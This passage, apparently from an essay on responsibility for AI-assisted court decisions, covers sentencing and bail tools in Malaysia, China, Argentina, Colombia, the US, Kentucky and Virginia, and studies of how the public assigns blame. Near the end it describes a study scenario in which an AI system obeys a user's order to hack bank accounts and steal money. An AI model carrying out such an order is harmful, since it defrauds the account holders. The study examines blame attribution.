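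Hamid Ismail, a lawyer for nearly two decades, was taken aback when a court in Sabah used the tool to help sentence one of his clients. He was uneasy that courts had started using it before lawyers, judges and the public understood it, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). Other defence lawyers had objected from the start. Wong replied at a press conference that they were entitled to object and that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until someone tested it in court, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

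This reply left the testing to the defendants. A man facing nine months for drug possession has little money for a constitutional case and may have finished his sentence before a higher court hears it. The judiciary had also helped develop the tool, so judges would be ruling on their own project. In *Ewert*, by contrast, Canadian judges expected the public body that used the tools to do the research.

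Wong added that defendants could change their plea after learning what sentence the software proposed. He seems to have meant this as a safeguard, and it does give defendants useful information. But the proposal can then contribute to a conviction as well as a sentence. Suppose a man with a weak defence sees a proposal of nine months, decides a trial is not worth the risk, and pleads guilty. If the magistrate then imposes twelve months, her freedom to override the tool has not protected him, because he relied on a number that did not bind her. The duty to explain this to him before he pleaded would most naturally fall on the magistrate and his own lawyer.

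The federal authorities planned to finish a nationwide trial of the tools in April 2022, although The Star found it unclear how courts would use them. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) called the tools' development "pioneering" and noted that Malaysia was reviewing its whole criminal justice system. Officials have consistently said that the software is a guide for decision-makers and should not replace human judgement.

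### Lifelong responsibility in China

The Supreme People's Court of China made a similar principle national policy in December 2022, in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*. Chinese courts were already using software to find similar cases, and some used it to suggest sentences. Under the *Opinions*, AI may never replace judges in making decisions, however advanced it becomes, and its output is for reference only. Judges may decline its help or stop using it at any time, and they bear final responsibility for the judgment.

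In many countries, that would mean little more than that the judge must give reasons and an appeal court may reverse her. In China it can also affect her personally, because the same court's 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility made judges answerable for life for the quality of the cases they handle. A judge may therefore have to account for a sentence long after she signed it, when the software she consulted may have changed.

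Under the 2015 opinions, a judge's lifelong responsibility makes her liable if she deliberately breaks the law in deciding a case, or if her gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. The opinions exempt reasonable disagreements about what the law means or what the evidence proves, and judgments that new evidence later shows to be wrong.

Together, the two documents prevent a judge who adopts a faulty recommendation from arguing that the decision was the software's. She can still argue that it was reasonable to trust the software, and the 2022 opinions do not settle when such trust becomes grossly negligent. She should have noticed if the recommendation took no account of an earlier conviction that was in the file on her desk, but she probably could not have known if the developer had given the wrong weight to the quantity of drugs. The opinions require AI systems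 to be open to review and testing, but that is work for developers and court administrators, and a fair system would not hold the judge liable for their failure to do it.

Personal liability could lead judges to check recommendations more carefully, which is presumably the aim. It could also lead them to follow recommendations they think are wrong. The 2022 opinions encourage software that warns court managers when a judgment differs from the usual outcome in similar cases, so a judge who overrides the tool may draw attention to herself.

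A judge may run less risk of punishment by following a recommended sentence, even when she believes it is worse for the defendant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees a 30 per cent chance that the recommended sentence is seriously wrong and a 20 per cent chance that her own preferred sentence is. She expects her superiors to punish 10 per cent of the serious mistakes that judges make by following the software and 40 per cent of those they make by overriding it. Her chance of punishment is then 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1) if she follows the recommendation and 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4) if she overrides it.

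The incentive disappears if her superiors treat careless agreement with the software as severely as careless disagreement. If either kind of mistake had a 40 per cent chance of being punished, following the software would carry a 12 per cent risk of punishment, and she would do better to impose the sentence she believed in. But careless agreement is harder to detect because the resulting sentence doesn't look unusual.

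American law separates a judge's duty to give reasons from liability for mistakes, while Chinese law joins them. Judge Horne had to give reasons for Eric Loomis's sentence but was immune from paying for a mistake. He therefore had no financial reason to use a risk score to protect himself or to examine it closely. A system like this relies on appeals to correct mistakes, and appeals work only if the judge's stated reasons show what went wrong.

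We think the separated system is the better starting point for sentencing tools, because a judge cannot find most of the faults that matter. Discipline can still have a place. A judge who never read the defendant's file failed to do something within her power, and a court can punish her for that without making her liable for the software's faults.

### The annulled conviction in Esquel

On 17 November 2023, someone broke into a flat in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. In June 2025, Judge Carlos Richeri convicted Raúl Payalef of the robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Much of the case rested on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer said he recognised Payalef in it, and an expert compared the images with photographs of Payalef, his clothes and his car.

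Payalef's lawyer challenged both pieces of evidence. He complained that he had not been able to check any formal record of how the police had extracted the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the date he had been given for the examination. Richeri rejected these arguments in point IV of his judgment. Just above that point, he had evidently forgotten to delete the line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

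The appeal judges found the line while reading his reasons. Payalef's lawyer had not complained about AI. In Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the three judges annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. They barred the prosecutors, who had failed to play the footage at the first trial, from showing it at the new one.

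Two months before the conviction, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, had approved its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). Under these rules, judges may use language models to draft documents and summarise information, but they must review everything the software produces, protect personal data, and never delegate a decision to it.

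The three appeal judges agreed that Richeri's judgment lacked adequate reasons, because nobody could trace where the reasons in point IV had come from. None of them found for certain that he had delegated his decision. Judge Carina Estefanía thought he probably had. Judge Martín Zacchino wrote that Richeri might have used the software to tidy up his own reasoning, or might have let it work out the legal answer, and that nobody could now tell which. Judge Hernán Dal Verme left the question to the disciplinary authorities.

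Estefanía pointed out that Richeri had not disclosed which program he used or what he had asked it to do, and that the names in point IV suggested he had not removed personal data. She also relied on the guarantee of the "natural judge", which allows only a judge appointed by law beforehand to try a case. Zacchino objected to the words "without citations" because readers need citations to check the sources. Dal Verme asked whether the software had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, which could have biased its answer on whether the evidence was valid. He also checked the record of the spoken verdict for an explanation from Richeri, but found only a statement that the evidence was valid.

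The passages Estefanía quoted from the rules required judges to supervise the software, but not to state in the judgment that they had used it. She derived the duty to disclose from general principles of transparency and supervision. That duty may be a good one, but a judge who reads only the specific rules could miss it, which is relevant to how much blame Richeri deserves for not disclosing that the software was used.

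A detail in one of Zacchino's footnotes seems more damaging than the stray line. Point IV describes the footage, which Payalef's lawyer was disputing, as "presented and reproduced", although the prosecutors had not played it at the trial. The mistake matters whether Richeri or the software wrote it, and an appeal court can find it by comparing the judgment with the record, without knowing how he drafted the judgment. If the software wrote it, the mistake is also much better evidence of poor supervision than the stray line, because a careful judge can easily overlook a line but should know what he saw in his own courtroom.

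### The reversal

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reinstated the conviction for the time being. It held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote a judgment does not prove either. The justices sent the case back to the Esquel chamber, with new members, to decide the complaints that Payalef's lawyer had actually made.

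The justices distinguished the contents of a judgment from the materials the judge considered in writing it. The judge who signs a judgment answers fully for its contents, and an appeal court can examine whether its reasons are logical, sufficient and consistent. But his deliberation is secret, and he does not have to account for the materials he used or rejected, because the justices thought this would threaten his independence. They confirmed that the rules on AI are binding duties of office, but a breach does not automatically invalidate a judgment.

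This ruling separates Hart's senses of responsibility unusually clearly. The judge's role-responsibility includes supervising the software, and he is answerable for the reasons he signs. Whether he should be disciplined is a separate question, and so is whether the conviction stands. The Esquel chamber, by contrast, had moved more or less directly from a failure in the judge's role to annulling his judgment.

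We agree with the highest court that a missing prompt alone should not overturn a conviction. If the reasons in point IV were sound and the evidence was valid, overturning it would give Payalef a second trial because of a drafting mistake that did him no harm, and would put the victims through the case again.

But the ruling makes it very difficult for a defendant to prove harm that did occur. If a judge let a language model decide a point, the best evidence would be the judge's exchange with the model, which the judge does not have to produce. Like Jeffrey Ewert in the Federal Court of Appeal, Payalef would have to prove something that only the other side could investigate. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Gardner's view that people should give the reasons they actually had. A judge who signs a persuasive text presents its reasons as his own, but if he adopted them only because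 they were ready to paste, they are not why he reached his decision.

Duff's idea of strict answerability suggests a middle course. An appeal court could ask a judge how he had used software only if the judgment contained clear signs that software had written part of it, and would annul the judgment only if he gave no adequate answer. In Esquel, neither ruling reports any explanation from Richeri. The chamber drew its conclusions from the line he left in, and the highest court held that the drafting was not a matter for review.

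Richeri does not seem to have been sanctioned for using the software either. According to Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* (2026), the chamber had sent the file to the highest court to consider discipline, and that referral remained in effect after the reversal. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reported that the province's judicial council dismissed a separate misconduct complaint against him in November 2026. Three lawyers had accused him of selling courses online, making improper remarks about his superiors on social media, and failing to step aside from a case, among other things. Their complaint did not include his use of AI, so its dismissal does not clear him of breaching the AI rules.

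### Clerks, language models and a Colombian test

Clerks in busy courts often write a draft that the judge revises and signs, a practice that long predates language models. Giammalva Bonfigli asks why a draft from software should violate the guarantee of the natural judge if a draft from a clerk does not.

Giammalva Bonfigli considers several differences between a clerk and a language model. A clerk is an identifiable official who is subject to discipline and has read the file, while a model is an outside product that has no institutional responsibility, may not have access to the file, and can invent facts or precedents. A judge may also supervise a clerk more closely than she checks text she is about to paste. He finds none of these differences decisive, since clerks make mistakes too and some judges sign clerks' drafts without reading them. In his view, the guarantee requires the judge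 to take responsibility for the reasoning and be able to defend it, and the real problem is how to verify that she examined the draft critically.

His argument about authorship is convincing, but the clerk's position matters more than he allows. If an appeal court or a disciplinary body doubts a draft, it can ask the clerk what the judge told her to write and what she changed afterwards. She can give her own reasons and may face consequences for giving false ones. A judge who works alone with a language model has no such witness. A record of the exchange could partly make up for this, but only if the judge keeps it.

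A judge in Colombia heard an appeal over whether a boy with autism should be exempt from part of the cost of his therapy, and ruled in the boy's favour. At the end of the judgment he printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case because of this and let the judgment stand in a 2024 ruling, T-323. It accepted that the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the software.

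The order of events matters for causation too. If the judge had firmly made up his mind before consulting ChatGPT, its answers did not cause the decision. But the court's test is lenient in practice, because the judge is usually the only person who knows which came first. Oddly, a judge passes the test most easily by consulting the software only after deciding, when it can do little to improve the decision.

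### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

Estefanía looked for earlier cases of judges misusing AI and found one American example, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey. He and Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, each withdrew an order in July 2025 because it contained serious errors. Both later told Senator Charles Grassley in letters that their staff had used AI. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case, without permission and against chambers policy, and he attributed the draft's release to human error. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft an order about a state law on diversity programmes in schools, and that his chambers had issued the draft before the usual review, which he called a lapse in human oversight. Neither judge blamed the software. Neals put more weight on the intern's breach of policy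 and Wingate on his own office's failure to check the draft, but both accepted that supervising the work was their job and said they had tightened their procedures. Although neither order was a criminal sentence, the letters are a good example of answerability without liability, since both judges explained what had happened despite being immune from damages.

Court guidance elsewhere mostly takes the same position. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, also from July 2025, allows judges and their staff to use AI, tells them to verify its output, and warns against delegating core judicial functions to it. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue in their names. It also says they do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, which is close to the view of Chubut's highest court.

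This guidance is clear about who answers for a judgment, but it gives an appeal court little help in finding out whether the judge checked the software's work. Courts could require judges to save their exchanges with a language model in a sealed file. The parties would not ordinarily see the file, which would protect the secrecy of deliberation, but an appeal court could open it if the judgment contained an invented precedent, a false statement about the evidence, or a line like the one in Esquel. If Richeri wrote point IV himself and asked only for help with the wording, he could have shown this with such a file.

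## What judges do with recommendations: Kentucky and Virginia

A judge's freedom to reject a recommendation was one reason the court in *Loomis* allowed the use of COMPAS, and one of the district judge's reasons for dismissing June Rodgers's lawsuit. Economists have used court records from Kentucky and Virginia to measure how judges exercise this freedom. In both states, recommendations changed some decisions, but judges still rejected about half of the recommendations.

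### Bail by telephone in Kentucky

Kentucky judges set bail over the phone, usually within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail. A pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and phoned the judge, who decided in a few minutes. The checklist gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. The officer told the judge only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

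In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk." The checklist stayed the same. Most agencies instead introduce a tool's forecasts and recommendations together, so nobody can tell which affects judges.

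Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions, made between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to waive money bail for those just below the line than for those just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because the word "high" itself made judges stricter and more people just above the line had felony convictions. The difference between the two gaps, 6.2 points, is an estimate of what the recommendation added.

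This estimate could still be too high, because the law also required officers to mention the risk level on every call, which some had not done before. To check how much this mattered, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Their increased use could therefore explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, meaning that about five or six of every 100 marginal defendants avoided money bail because of the recommendation. Judges waived money bail for only 16 per cent of people just above the line where the recommendation changes, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

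The law recommended a much bigger change than judges made. About 90 per cent of defendants scored low or moderate, so legislators were recommending leniency for nearly three times as many people as had been receiving it. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases in which the law advised against it. Legislators could have matched judges' earlier practice by setting the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14, without changing any forecasts. The choice of 14 was therefore a policy decision, and the legislature was answerable for it.

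A drop in money bail also does not produce an equal drop in the number of people jailed, since some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway. This may partly explain why an early American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates.

### Did the recommendation protect judges from blame?

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though most of them already knew the risk level, which suggests that it did more than give them information. The clearest evidence comes from people who faced a minor charge and had no risk factors. Judges could see without a tool that these people were low risk, yet the share for whom they waived money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

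Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the legislature's advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the people who receive money bail stay in jail, and that a judge counts each detention as 2 points of harm to herself. Setting money bail then has an expected harm of 1 point. If she expects 10 points of harm when someone she released without money bail commits a crime, she will release people this way only if their chance of doing so is below 10 per cent. If a recommendation reduces the 10 points to 6, her limit rises to about 17 per cent. She now releases a defendant with a 15 per cent chance, although neither the forecast nor her opinion of it has changed.

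The reduced "liability" in Albright's model is blame, or the loss of an election that may follow from it. This is not legal liability in Hart's sense, because judges were already immune from paying damages.

The data are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but they do not show the judges' motives. Albright models judges as caring only about their reputations, and the support for this is anecdotal, such as reports that New York City judges said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Kentucky judge might instead have followed the recommendation because she thought elected legislators were entitled to set bail policy, or because agreeing took slightly less effort than overriding. Either motive would produce the same rise in lenient decisions as concern for reputation. Albright's wording of the explanation has also become more cautious.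 An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* refers to "reputational cover", while the newest refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

Research on elections offers some indirect support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny evidently affected them, but a judge who wants to look tough might detain more people before an election even without a tool. A better test would be whether advice to release someone has a larger effect on judges who are about to face voters, as it should if judges value the protection a recommendation gives them.

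Even if Albright is right, protection from blame could improve some decisions. A judge hears about it when someone she released commits a crime, but she can't find out which of the people she detained would have behaved well. Fear of blame therefore pushes her towards detention. A recommendation to release can offset this pressure, but a recommendation to detain would make the problem worse. Judges may respond this way even if they are mistaken in believing that the public blames them less for following advice.

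### Diversion from prison in Virginia

Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. According to *Assessing Risk*, it turned to risk assessment to offset the cost, aiming to divert 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from prison to probation or another lighter punishment. The state's sentencing commission built a points checklist to identify the people least likely to commit another felony within three years, and courts across the state adopted it in July 2002.

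In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in the checklist for eligible people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If the score was low enough, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front of the judge's papers. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. But for a low-risk offender, both diversion and the usual jail or prison term counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could reject the recommendation without giving a reason.

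Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed the recommendation to divert in 44 per cent of cases. The recommendation still affected sentencing, as people who narrowly missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people who narrowly qualified, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

Judges departed from the tool more often for some people than for others. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, and adjusts for differences between judges. Converted into percentages, its estimates imply that sentences were about 23 per cent shorter for defendants under 23 than for older defendants, about 12 per cent shorter for women than for men, and about 13 per cent longer for Black defendants than for other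 defendants.

The leniency towards young people is easy to defend. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having served five or more previous terms in jail or prison added 9. Youth predicts reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less mature. A judge who overrides the tool for this reason is doing what her role requires, since she has to consider what the defendant deserves as well as what he might do. Nothing similar justifies longer sentences for Black defendants. The sentencing commission received the paperwork for every felony sentence, so it could look for a pattern of unfair treatment by judges that no single case would prove.

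The tool did not achieve the legislature's aims. The share of nonviolent offenders going to jail or prison stayed about the same, because judges became more lenient towards people whose box was ticked but harsher towards those whose box was not. Reoffending did not reliably fall, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time. The final version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

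Following the tool more strictly would have advanced one of those aims but set back the other somewhat. In one of the simulations in the appendix, every low-risk offender avoids jail and prison, and the share of eligible offenders behind bars falls by about 19 percentage points. Reoffending would have been slightly higher, according to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The tool was also not very accurate, so a judge who ignored it lost little information. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

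Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only extend the recommended range upwards, for people with high scores. Yet after its adoption, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a "second opinion" to point to if the offender committed another crime. This is more direct evidence for the anticipated-blame explanation than anything from Kentucky, because it comes from judges themselves. But people sometimes misjudge their own motives, and the judges may also have taken a low score as evidence that the offender was less dangerous than they had thought.

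It is also sometimes unclear whether the judge chose to depart from the tool's advice. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence often agree on a specific sentence. The judge can reject the agreement, but must then hand the case to another judge. If a prosecutor insists on six months in jail for a low-risk offender and the judge approves it, the case is recorded as a judge rejecting the tool's advice, although the prosecutor largely determined the sentence.

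### Reoffending after judges reject the advice

A newer study of Virginia, led by Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University, covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions and was more favourable to the tool. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. They also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. These results are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's, because recommendations can help the offenders who receive them while judges become harsher towards everyone else.

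Ho also found that Black offenders whom the tool recommended for alternatives were 6 per cent less likely to get them than similar white offenders, and that their jail terms averaged a month longer. Ho proposes that judges pause and reconsider before they depart from the tool's recommendation.

When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71 per cent if the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

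The two percentages cannot establish this, because judges chose whom to lock up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge sees things a tool does not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose two men have the same low score, but one has just told the court he intends to go back to selling drugs. The judge jails that man and diverts the other. If the jailed man is more likely to reoffend after his release, jail may have made him worse, or the judge may have been right about him. If judges judged well, we would expect the people they refused to divert to reoffend at a higher rate.

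Comparing people just above and below the cut-off avoids much of this problem, because they are otherwise very similar. When Stevenson and Doleac made this comparison, they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This is partly because people commit fewer crimes in the community while they are locked up, so the result does not show that jail reforms anyone. Still, it does not support the idea that judges caused the extra reoffending by rejecting the advice.

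### Do judges rely on tools too much?

In Pennsylvania, the main problem was that judges mostly did not use the risk tool the state has had since 2020, which is meant to help them find candidates for alternative sentences. The tool uses facts such as age and the number of earlier convictions to estimate the chance of a new conviction within three years of release. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. She attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts worked. Counties had different customs about pre-sentence reports, the sentencing commission had altered the tool in response to years of criticism, and information about it did not reach judges reliably.

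Some Virginia judges were just as unimpressed. One remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the risk tool's results for nonviolent offenders.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on them. They give particular weight to the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions agreed with the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation about 70 per cent of the time when they had the score, but having it did not significantly change how often they made mistakes. As with Britain's pre-sentence reports, frequent agreement does not prove that judges defer to the recommendations.

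The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) notes that the trial's data came from a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who saw scores only in even-numbered cases. It argues that a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may ignore them to treat everyone alike. A judge who saw them in every case might depend on them more.

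Judges can also follow a recommendation that is wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which examined arithmetic mistakes in sentencing-guideline worksheets. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence that the judge imposed. The judges could depart from the wrong figure, but this discretion did not reliably protect defendants from the mistakes.

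Overriding can also introduce mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to detain people who lived out of state, although this is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime. The study covered only 62 judges, so these explanations are tentative.

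### Time, information and a real option to override

In both Kentucky and Virginia, the law left the decision to judges and made the tool's recommendation advisory. But judges in the two states worked under very different conditions.

| Condition | Kentucky bail calls after June 2011 | Virginia sentencing in the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes on the phone | A hearing in court |
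| Information | The officer's account and a risk level, without the points | The full worksheets, without any estimated probability of reoffending |
| Option to override | A few spoken words | No reason needed to refuse diversion, but a plea agreement might already have settled the sentence |

The Kentucky judges could easily override a recommendation, but they had few ways to know when they should. Their main difficulty was that they could not examine the advice. A defendant with 6 points and one with 13 were both "moderate", and a judge on a short call was unlikely to discover the difference. She probably would not have found out either if the officer had counted someone else's conviction.

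The judge still had capacity-responsibility, because her mental abilities are the same whether her call lasts two minutes or two hours. If court administrators gave her the completed checklist and half an hour, she could do the job much better with the same abilities. Extreme exhaustion might be a borderline case, since it can temporarily impair reasoning, but an ordinary shortage of time does not.

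The distinction affects who has to put things right. A judge who lacks the capacity to deliberate should not be deciding cases, and she might have an excuse for her mistakes. If a judge has that capacity but lacks time or information, the officials who designed the procedure have failed in their own role. She has a duty she cannot realistically carry out, like the driver whom Porter and colleagues imagine having to take over a vehicle instantly. A legislature cannot make judges an effective check on a tool merely by letting them disagree with it.

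The judge remains answerable for the bail decision, but a short call limits the answer she can give. The phrase "flight risk" would not tell a reviewer why this defendant was likely to flee. Wisconsin's requirement that judges state independent reasons would be hard to meet in such a call. Whether she deserves blame for missing an error depends on what she could have done about it. If something the officer said contradicted the risk level and she did not ask about it, she was careless. If the error was in a checklist she never saw, the blame belongs elsewhere, perhaps with the officer who made the error or with whoever decided that judges did not need to see the checklist.

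## How the public assigns responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

Judges may follow a recommendation partly because they expect the public to blame them less if the decision turns out badly. Researchers have tested whether the public does blame them less by giving people short scenarios about harmful decisions and asking who was responsible. The answers also help show whether people without legal training distinguish the senses of responsibility that Hart did. Two of the main studies concern judges in criminal cases. The rest concern civil lawsuits, bank loans, cars, drones and computer crime, so they are only indirect evidence about risk tools.

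### Eight kinds of responsibility in a bail decision

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two online experiments about bail, with 200 and 194 valid participants. All lived in the United States but were younger, better educated and much more liberal than its population. In the first experiment, participants read that inexperienced judges in Broward County, Florida, got advice sometimes from an AI program and sometimes from another judge. In the second, the program made some of the decisions and a human judge made the others.

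Each participant read eight cases based on real COMPAS records. The researchers turned scores from 1 to 5 into advice to "grant bail" and scores from 6 to 10 into advice to "deny bail". They also told participants whether each defendant committed another crime within two years. In the first experiment, the judge always followed the advice.

Participants then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Some saw statements about protecting the defendant's rights, and others saw statements about preventing further crimes. The table matches the eight kinds of responsibility with the terms used for the court cases and shows how much higher participants rated humans than AI programs.

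| What the statement said about the human or program | Closest term | Gap for advisers | Gap for decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the authority to do the job | Role-responsibility | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills to do it | Capacity-responsibility, loosely | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has it as their task | Role-responsibility | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure that the right outcome happens | Role-responsibility | 0.28 | 0.21 |
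| Should justify the advice or decision | Answerability | 0.17 | No reliable gap |
| Led to the outcome | Causal responsibility | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |
| Should get the blame for a bad outcome | Moral liability | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |
| Should get the praise for a good outcome | Moral responsibility | No reliable gap | 0.46 |
| Should compensate those harmed | Legal liability | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |

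The table has nine rows because Lima and colleagues counted blame and praise as one kind of responsibility but measured them separately. Some rows match Hart's categories only loosely. Having a skill is not the same as having capacity-responsibility, and someone can think an adviser should pay compensation without believing the law requires it.

The ratings fell into two clusters. People who agreed strongly that an adviser had the task also tended to agree that it had the authority, the skills and the obligation. Ratings of cause, blame, praise and liability also rose and fell together, while ratings of answerability belonged to neither cluster.

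Participants thought that humans had considerably more authority and skill than AI programs, but they blamed the two about equally, with gaps of only 0.11 points for advisers and 0.03 for decision-makers. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all. At least 21 American states paid nothing to people whom courts had wrongly convicted, and Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may therefore have rated liability low because they thought that nobody owed compensation, or that the government did.

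Participants gave answerability the highest ratings for both humans and programs. Whether the defendant reoffended did not reliably affect these ratings, though it did affect ratings of cause and blame. This fits the idea that a judge owes reasons for her correct decisions as well as her mistakes.

The questionnaire's wording may partly explain why answerability stood apart from the other statements, though. The others mentioned either the defendant's rights or further crimes, depending on the version, and most were rated higher in the version about rights. The answerability statement was the same in both versions, so this difference could not affect its ratings.

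It is also unclear what participants wanted from the program. On Gardner's view, a tool has no reasons of its own to give. Participants may have wanted a list of the factors behind its advice, or may have meant that somebody should explain the advice, but they could not specify which when responding to the statement.

### Do people confuse contribution with blame?

The correlation between ratings of cause and blame does not establish that ordinary people fail to distinguish them. Suppose three participants rate an adviser's causal contribution at 3, 2 and 1, and its blame at 1, 0 and −1. The ratings correlate perfectly, yet all three participants rated contribution higher than blame.

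Judgments of cause and blame, though different, can also rise together because something else affects both. Participants rated the adviser's contribution about one point higher when it recommended bail than when it opposed bail, and they blamed it about 0.9 points more. Lima and colleagues still found a link between cause and blame after allowing for such features of the cases, so these features can explain only part of it.

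Another part may be that people treat contribution as a condition of blame. The psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues described how this could work in their 2014 "path model of blame". In this model, an observer who notices that an event broke a norm first asks whether a particular person caused it. If not, the observer gives that person little or no blame. If so, the observer asks whether the person acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers whether the person had good reasons. If the harm was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and could have done so.

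The path model puts several of Hart's senses of responsibility in order, with causal responsibility first, then role and ability, and blame last. It predicts that people will blame a judge who missed an error visible in the file in front of her much more than one who missed an error in a form she never saw. Someone who reasons this way distinguishes contribution from blame, but will still rate both low for anyone who played no part.

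Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on 199 mock jurors, who answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal contribution, intentions, obligations and abilities and then divided the fault. The model was much better at predicting who would get more fault than at predicting how much. When a juror's answers implied that one party was more to blame than another, the juror gave that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent if each juror's percentages were shuffled at random among the parties. When the answers implied that two parties were equally to blame, jurors gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent by chance.

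The model does not fully explain the bail experiments either. Lima and colleagues use it to explain why participants blamed humans and programs equally, since they thought both had contributed equally. But participants also thought the programs had less skill and less of an obligation to prevent harm, so under the model's later steps we would expect them to blame the programs less.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides better evidence that people can separate contribution from blame. Participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts, then rated the system and its user separately, from 0 to 100, on causing the loss and on blame. In the version where the user ordered the hacking and the system obeyed, participants gave the system 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. They gave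 the user 82 for causing the loss and 87 for blame.

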